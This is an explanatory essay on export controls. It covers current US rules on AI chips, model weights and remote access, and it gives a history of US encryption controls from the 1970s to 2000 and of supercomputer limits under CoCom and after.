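# Export controls on artificial intelligence: how governments use them, and how companies and researchers limit them

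## What export controls are and who can push back

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or to certain users, without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and to the making of such chips, mainly to stop China from obtaining or producing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export rules on AI technology.

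The US government has pursued several aims with these rules. BIS presented the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The December 2024 rules were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 BIS set out to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and large chip clusters through what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Controls can also provide leverage in negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended the measure six weeks later for a year as part of a trade deal with China, as Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S.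 Agreement with China* (2025) reports. Whether a control has succeeded depends on its aim, since a rule that delays a rival by two years slows its progress but does not deny it the technology.

The statute behind the controls is narrower than this practice. Its *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code permits export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. The controls may go only as far as necessary to withhold items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, or to further foreign policy significantly. Gaining bargaining power fits these purposes only if it counts as foreign policy. Companies can cite the duty to weigh economic effects when they oppose any new rule.

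Chips are easier to control than software. Sellers can count them, customs officers can inspect shipments, and a large AI cluster needs thousands of them, along with a building and a power supply. Few firms can design or make the most advanced chips, so a rule aimed at designers, factories and packaging companies reaches most of the supply. Software is harder to contain because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them and send them over a network. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* cites the weights' "digital nature" as the reason for a substantial risk that they will end up in a country for which the holder needed a licence.

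Even a countable object is worth controlling only if the target cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. Officials call the existence of such alternatives foreign availability. According to a history from the National Academies, American officials recognised after the Second World War that controls by the United States alone would not work on goods that other sources freely sold. The United States and its allies therefore set up a Coordinating Committee, CoCom, in 1949 to run a common embargo. Sellers usually object to controls on the same grounds, arguing that where a rival product exists, they lose a sale and the target is barely affected.

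### The American legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main U.S. export control statute. Under its section on the *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, the President controls exports, "reexports" (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Other export control laws include the Arms Export Control Act and a statute on economic emergencies, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

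BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that a person has no obligations under the regulations unless the item or activity involved is "subject to the EAR". Two rules widen that scope considerably. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools, so a chip made in Taiwan may need a US licence. The deemed export rule covers showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country even though nothing has crossed a border.

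For items within the scope, BIS can require a licence based on four things. The first is the item itself. The Commerce Control List classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. The second is the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for AI is D:5, which consists of arms-embargoed countries, including China. Governments lobby over their place in these groups, and it can change quickly. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes how a July 2026 rule removed the United Arab Emirates from two groups that had limited its access to several licence exceptions. Four months later, BIS imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

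BIS can also control exports by end use (what the buyer will do with the item) and by end user (who the buyer is). The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive specified items only under licence. A newer one depends on who owns the buyer. According to *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500, advanced chips already needed a licence before November 2026 if they were going to about 40 countries or, anywhere in the world, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

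BIS can also restrict a single company privately, by sending it an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip and chip-equipment sales to China, often as a precursor to a public rule. The letters are fast and need no public comment, so outsiders have little chance to contest them before they take effect.

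### One order, from enquiry to licence

Suppose that in December 2026 a server maker in Texas receives an order from a Malaysian data-centre company for 500 servers, each with eight advanced AI chips. The goods are in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR. The seller classifies them under 4A090. If it were unsure, it could ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion.

The seller next checks the destination. Since 19 November 2026, a destination in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has been enough on its own to require a licence, under a rule that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises. The seller could avoid the requirement if the buyer had an American headquarters or ultimate parent, but would then have to send BIS monthly reports. This buyer is Malaysian-owned, so the seller needs a licence.

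The seller must also examine the buyer, because the application has to cover the buyer and its plans. The seller checks the Entity List, traces the buyer's ownership and asks who will rent the machines. The November rule separately requires a licence for any data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, the American measure of computing speed, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Any capacity the Malaysian company plans to rent to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts towards that limit, as does capacity at other sites that the company runs as one pool.

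The rules also cover a seller who might prefer not to know all this. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the seller must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its own customers. If the buyer cannot or will not supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls such a refusal a red flag that the seller has to resolve before shipping.

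The seller then applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has attached to the control. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, it approves unless there is a special reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, it starts with neither presumption. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) found both presumptions in a single chip control as of April 2024. Buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent faced a presumption of denial, while many buyers from the United States and its close partners had a presumption of approval. For the data-centre control of November 2026, BIS chose case-by-case review, which gives it the most discretion and makes the outcome hardest for applicants to predict.

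Licences usually come with conditions. According to Baker McKenzie, applicants for AI-chip licences have had to certify that no prohibited party will get remote access and describe the site's physical security. Where the buyer rents out computing power, they have also had to give an assurance that model weights trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without authorisation. Obligations also continue after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a separate authorisation if it later starts renting them to restricted companies above the threshold, even if the chips have not moved.

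### What the rules leave out

Two exemptions from the EAR protect the exchange of knowledge. The first covers published technology and software, meaning material that is open to the public without restriction on its further spread. Patents and the content of university catalogue courses are also not subject to the EAR. The second exemption covers fundamental research, which BIS's rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a large segment of academic research qualifies, whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

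A sponsor may review a draft to protect its own secrets, or delay it briefly for a patent, without ending the exemption. But once a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, the rules apply to it again. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology given to researchers as an input. A university group that releases a model's weights to everyone therefore has a stronger claim to exemption than a company that keeps its weights secret. The AI Diffusion Rule made a similar distinction by controlling the weights of "closed-weight" models only, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the weights control in November 2026. Neither exemption helps a chip seller, because chips are physical goods and can't be published.

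That exception does not fully cover encryption. Under a note that BIS still keeps in the regulations, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is subject to them.

A third gap came from how BIS interpreted the rules. In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", and added that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. People who cite the opinion tend to leave out its limits. Sending the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions would still be an export, and an American provider would still need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons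 work. BIS also limited its answer to the facts in the company's letter, including that the provider could not see what the customer was running.

Two further opinions built on it. The first, in 2011, held that a provider does not make a deemed export of its customers' data merely because foreign administrators maintain the system, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains. The second, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), held that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it has received no export of software. DeButts (2014) read the three opinions together as a complete account of how a cloud company could serve foreigners without a licence. The industry relied on that reading for more than a decade.

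BIS has since moved away from it for AI. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In June 2026 Commerce treated network access to two models from the AI company Anthropic as an export, and the November rule followed. It is unsettled whether ECRA allows this. BIS itself had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law. The November rule probably has a firmer legal basis than the June measure, because it attaches the licence to the hardware and treats a change of use as a transfer of that hardware, while a direct control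 on access is not tied to a physical item.

### Who can push back

Before most of these contests began, Jade Leung modeled how the state, firms and researchers interact over technologies with both great economic value and military importance, in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis. In the model, the state needs firms for the technology, and both fund research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from spreading knowledge, talent and products to its adversaries, and conflict follows. Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, then predicted that in AI researchers would lose political influence and the state would exert more control, partly through export controls. Three cases from one country are limited evidence for such a forecast, but the prediction about state control has held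 up well. The prediction about researchers is harder to assess. Others at the time expected researchers to gain influence, because employees of AI firms had been protesting.

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer et al., 2021), published by the research organisation GovAI, ranks ten American policy tools by how likely the government was to use them on AI for explicit national-security purposes. Export controls come third, after federal research spending and restrictions on foreign investment. Secrecy orders and the screening of papers before publication, which would directly affect researchers, come sixth and seventh. If the ranking is right, firms should expect government intervention sooner and more often than academics should.

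Firms also have the most ways to push back. They can lobby against a rule. When the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, the chip designer Nvidia publicly called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Firms can redesign a product so that it falls just under a limit. They can also sue, although ECRA exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, which pushes challengers towards arguing that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made that argument against the June 2026 order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

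Researchers have less money than companies but one unusual legal advantage. The fundamental research exemption applies only if they haven't accepted restrictions, so a scientist who turns down a contract with a secrecy clause keeps the work outside the EAR. Once the work is published, it can't be withdrawn. Researchers can also testify about whether a proposed limit would work as officials expect. Employees have more leverage the harder they are to replace. They can write open letters or resign, which puts pressure on their employer directly and on the government only through the employer.

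Voters play little part in Leung's three-sided model. They influence export controls mainly through Congress, which wrote ECRA and can widen or narrow it. Anyone may also comment on a published rule, and the comment period for the November 2026 rule runs to 19 January 2027. An is-informed letter goes through neither Congress nor public comment, and voters often learn of one only if the company that received it chooses to disclose it.

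## Cryptography: controls from the 1970s to 2000

From the 1970s to 2000, academics, software companies and civil-liberties lawyers fought the US government over exports of encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Officials argued throughout the dispute that if good encryption spread abroad, the agency could read less foreign communication.

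For most of that time, the State Department controlled nearly all encryption as a munition, listing it with tanks and radar systems on the US Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act. Sellers seeking looser export controls usually argued that buyers could get similar products from foreign suppliers. The law on dual-use goods required officials to consider this foreign availability, but the Arms Export Control Act did not, according to *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a report for Congress. The Act also barred courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the list.

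### The 1977 letter and the voluntary review of papers

Academics were the first to come into conflict with the controls. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on a declassified history of the NSA, the agency accepted that they had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work, warning that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the arms-export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee found he had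 written on his own initiative.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he could keep publishing. The lawyer thought he could, but told him that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer advised Hellman to speak in their place, because Stanford could more easily justify defending an employee, and a tenured professor could better survive a long case. The students stood on stage while he talked, and the government took no action.

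Officials could act more directly through patent law. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device for which the university had sought a patent. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he did. The office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

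Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the month of Meyer's letter, first sought a law restricting cryptographic research. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's own history, and he turned to voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed that authors could choose to send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could, and authors could refuse to make them. Davida, a member, was the only dissenter. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

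By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and settled both to the authors' satisfaction. These figures are weak evidence of how well the system would have coped with a dangerous paper, because the ideas that worried the agency most were already public. In 1977 three researchers at MIT had offered a report on their RSA cipher to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for a copy. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein also doubted that the system would transfer easily to other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one government agency that understood the work. The arrangement lasted about a decade, until cryptography had too many uses for it to work.

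The NSA also tried to influence what researchers worked on by reviewing grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation. In 1980 it objected to proposals from two of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, and suggested that they seek NSA funding. Adleman feared that his work would be classified and insisted on Foundation funding. The Foundation funded him on the condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a softer version.

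### Key length and the weak export version

The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data, which banks and other businesses would probably adopt too. IBM had already built a cipher with a 128-bit key. According to the history that Corrigan-Gibbs cites, the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key of its proposed standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1979 Inman called the allegation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". He has since acknowledged that the agency wanted a cipher that would keep out commercial competitors but not a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort.

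A key's length determines how many guesses an attacker may need, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, which is 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

In 1992 software publishers and the government agreed that mass-market programs could be exported after a quick review if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Companies and activists then set out to show how little protection short keys gave. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted looser rules, offered prizes for breaking test messages. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. That June a network of volunteers found a 56-bit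 DES key in 96 days, and early in 1998 another network found one in 39 days.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. An intelligence agency with a much larger budget could presumably search faster. The people who ran these searches all wanted the controls to fail, but anyone could check the keys they found.

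Export controls often left Americans with weaker encryption too. Industry told Congress that making separate domestic and foreign products was impractical, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that some smaller security-software firms could not feasibly do it. Such a firm could either give up exports or sell everyone the weaker product. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, could afford two versions, but its American customers were still not fully protected, because websites that wanted foreign visitors had to accept 40-bit keys, the longest that many of those visitors' browsers offered.

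### PGP, Clipper and the push for spare keys

Free software got around the limit more easily. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. Copies spread over the internet and were soon in use abroad. For years Zimmermann risked prison while federal prosecutors investigated him for exporting a munition without a licence. The investigation could not bring back the copies, and prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the source code as a book, which the State Department did not try to stop.

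The Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that police could still decrypt. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a "voluntary program" for securing telephone calls with the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. USACM (1994), a policy committee of computer scientists, examined the plan at length.

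To allow government access, each Clipper device sent a block of data with the call. The block contained the call's encryption key, itself encrypted, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message, but investigators who opened the block would find no usable key. Few callers would wait that long, so the method was better suited to stored messages. It did not break the cipher, but it showed that users could keep Clipper's strong encryption without giving the government access. Few private customers bought the devices.

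The Clinton administration then used export policy to promote "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare decryption key. In late 1996 President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which offered easier terms for products with key recovery. Companies could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery. No statute restricted the encryption that Americans used at home, but export rules could still affect domestic users, since a company that built key recovery for foreign buyers might well put it in everything it sold.

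By then, however, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had advised the government to relax export controls progressively without abolishing them, and to let 56-bit products go abroad easily. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had received classified briefings, which the study group of 1980 had not. They concluded that the country could hold a reasonable debate on cryptography without classified information. This made it harder for officials to claim that their critics would agree with them if they knew the classified information.

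### Code as speech in three courts

Three plaintiffs challenged the controls under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Philip Karn, an engineer, brought the narrowest case. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier whose final part contains source code for several ciphers. The department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article.

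In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He applied a lenient test because, in his view, the government controlled the diskette for what the software could do and had no interest in suppressing the ideas in it. Under that test, the rule had to serve a substantial public interest and restrict speech no more than that interest required. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey regarded this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he thought courts should not review. He found it reasonable to treat the book and the diskette differently because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. By this reasoning, the control could be lawful even if its only effect was to make a foreign government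 type in the code.

The D.C. Circuit's *Decision in Karn Case* (1997) sent the case back to the lower court without settling these issues, because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls while the appeal was pending.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, the academic paper describing it and his English instructions for it. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December, Patel (1996) found in *Bernstein v. United States Department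 of State* that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version of the system.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test it. The code was still protected even though a computer could also run it. She also objected that the licensing rules let officials refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had to decide within 90 days, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a final refusal. Fletcher stressed that the holding was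 narrow. It did not make all software speech, and she expressed no view on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes exchange source code to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, and kept them in force for everyone else. This is a serious objection to the majority's approach, because a commercial exporter and a graduate student may send the same code for different reasons.

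The Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the rules before that hearing, and the court returned the case to Patel, so Fletcher's opinion, the best known in the dispute, never became binding precedent. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

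The decision that survived concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter but required a licence for four of his five programs. The trial judge held that the code's function outweighed its expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin reversed that ruling for the Sixth Circuit, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Martin added that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. He sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. No appeals court reached a lasting decision on whether the encryption controls themselves were constitutional.

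### Why the government retreated

The Commerce Department loosened the controls in stages, which Grimmett sets out:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Easier terms for commercial products with key recovery and for financial institutions |
| 1998 | Looser rules for 56-bit products generally, and for stronger ones going to US subsidiaries, insurance companies and some other users; less insistence on key recovery |
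| January 2000 | Any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries that the US lists as supporting terrorism |
| October 2000 | Simpler rules for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union |

The January 2000 rule also freed publicly available source code, as the three plaintiffs had wanted. *First Amendment Freedoms and the Encryption Export Battle* (McClure, 2021) credits the Bernstein litigation with helping opponents of the controls win. The timing gives this some support, since the government changed the rules shortly before Patel's ruling in December 1996 and again before the Ninth Circuit could rehear the case. Karn let the courts dismiss his suit as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

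However, the court cases cannot explain most of the relaxation of controls. The changes of 1996 and 1998 came before the government had lost any appeal, and they favoured banks, insurers and the foreign offices of American companies. The January 2000 rule also loosened controls on compiled commercial products, which no court had protected. If the government had worried only about losing Bernstein's case, it could have exempted source code and kept its other controls.

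Commercial pressure fits this pattern better. In June 1999 witnesses from IBM, Microsoft and an industry coalition testified to Congress. The industry argued that controls would hand a growing market to foreign competitors, and its witnesses described 128-bit keys as the world standard and the minimum for new internet applications. Three House committees had backed a bill to force looser controls, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees produced much more restrictive versions. The bill never passed, but the administration announced its own relaxation that September. When companies and privacy groups criticised the draft rules, the Commerce Department loosened them further.

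The companies' case depended on foreign availability, and the evidence for that was mixed. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found competition from British, German and Israeli exporters. It concluded that controls had reduced American firms' market share in 14 countries but had made little or no difference in seven others, and that American firms were keeping pace with foreign demand overall. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, though the count does not show how good the products were or how many people used them.

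Foreign availability doesn't explain the date either, because Karn had been making that argument without success since the mid-1990s. Then ordinary businesses began to need encryption for online sales. American companies could now lose those customers to foreign alternatives, and Congress heard about the problem.

There is less evidence that the security agencies changed their minds. The Justice Department was still making the case for controls in June 1999. The administration had stopped using export rules to promote key recovery, but this may mean only that buyers and companies had rejected the idea. Inman changed his view, but long after he had left office. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly researchers could produce systems to protect companies' secrets, and cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Wallerstein had already made this argument in 1982, warning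 that foreign agents might manipulate commercial data and that too much secrecy about encryption could itself harm national security.

The most plausible account is that demand from online commerce gave companies a reason to oppose the controls and Congress a reason to listen to them, while the lawsuits secured the exemption for public source code. The causes are hard to separate with confidence because the events of 1999 came so close together. The Ninth Circuit ruled in May, Hoffman published his count and the companies testified in June, and the administration agreed to relax the controls in September.

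### What remained, and what the controls achieved

The retreat left a licensing system in place, and encryption stayed on the Commerce Control List. In principle, most electronic encryption software still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, but exporters relied on exceptions to avoid applying. They had to submit many products for technical review before using an exception, and sales to some foreign governments still needed a licence. Anyone who posted encryption source code publicly had to tell the Commerce Department where it was. In 1998, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, had agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits.

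No one can measure from public evidence how much intelligence the controls preserved, because what the NSA could read remains secret. Inman recalled that less foreign traffic ended up encrypted than the agency had projected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared. He attributed this to a lack of demand outside governments, even after good products became available. Hellman added that people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an agency read their traffic. If they are right, the controls were only part of the reason the damage was limited. The controls probably mainly affected people who never thought about encryption and used whatever came with American software, which for much of the 1990s meant 40-bit keys. A foreign ministry or criminal group that cared about secrecy could obtain PGP instead.

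The weak versions remained in use after the rules that had produced them ended. Many web servers kept an "export" mode for old foreign browsers, and programmers copied it from one release to the next. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited this mode. The export rules had limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA keys need to be longer than DES keys because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number instead of guessing. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could ask the site for its export mode, and flawed browsers accepted the short key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Scans found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA keys.

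Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Many servers used the same few 512-bit numbers for their export mode. After computing on one of these numbers for about a week, the team could break an individual connection that used it in around a minute. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of secure sites still supported the export version. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys, which American exporters had not needed for 15 years.

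## Supercomputers, satellites and intrusion software

Outsiders can sometimes see that an export control is failing before the government admits it. In the 1990s the American legal limit for supercomputers rose so slowly that ordinary computers overtook it. In the 2000s a European manufacturer got around American controls by designing satellites without American parts, and advertised them as such. In 2015 security researchers showed that a rule aimed at spyware was defined so broadly that it covered their daily work.

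### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom coordinated Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc until 1994. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) cite the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology after the Cold War as evidence of CoCom's effect, though central planning probably explains some of that too. CoCom had no inspectors, so it relied on each government to police its own companies.

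Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom's rules barred the sale of the machines, which could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from a man who had worked for the trading company involved, and it became public in 1987.

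In response, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports of this kind from three years to five. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and barred Toshiba itself from federal contracts, both for three years. Congress acted without settling how much the machines had helped the Soviet navy, and analysts still disagree about it. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Breaches by computer and satellite companies drew a similar reaction in the late 1990s, when most of the industry was asking for looser rules.

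CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 40 members by 2006, including Russia. It keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides which licences to grant. Members report refusals to one another, but one can still approve a sale that another has refused.

### The supercomputer limit, 1992 to 2006

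For export controls, the United States measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processing unit could calculate, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for the whole machine. This theoretical speed might differ a good deal from the machine's speed on a real program.

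In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more. The Clinton administration decided in September 1993 to raise this threshold to 2,000 and to ask CoCom for a general control level of 500, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). CoCom settled on 260 instead of 500. Japan, which had coordinated its supercomputer sales with the United States since 1984, would accept a supercomputer threshold of only 1,500.

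From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, for countries that posed a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion. The limit above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence rose about 730-fold in eight years:

| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Background |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 260 | New CoCom level |
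| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Officials expected machines of this speed to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | Laptops were about to pass 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Faster mass-market processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | A common server of 26,000 due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton now favoured ending the controls |
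| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 Intel Itanium chips would reach this speed |

The 1996 limits rested largely on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They tried to establish when a computer becomes too common to control. Their criteria included its size and price, the number sold, whether resellers handled it and whether buyers could upgrade it themselves. They argued that after a model has been on the market for about two years, owners start replacing it and its maker loses track of the old machines. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

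*Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found no empirical evidence behind these conclusions. The study's threshold for a model too numerous to track ranged from 200 units to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use faster machines for military purposes, but it said that the government had not gathered enough information. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000, a level the study described as impossible to enforce.

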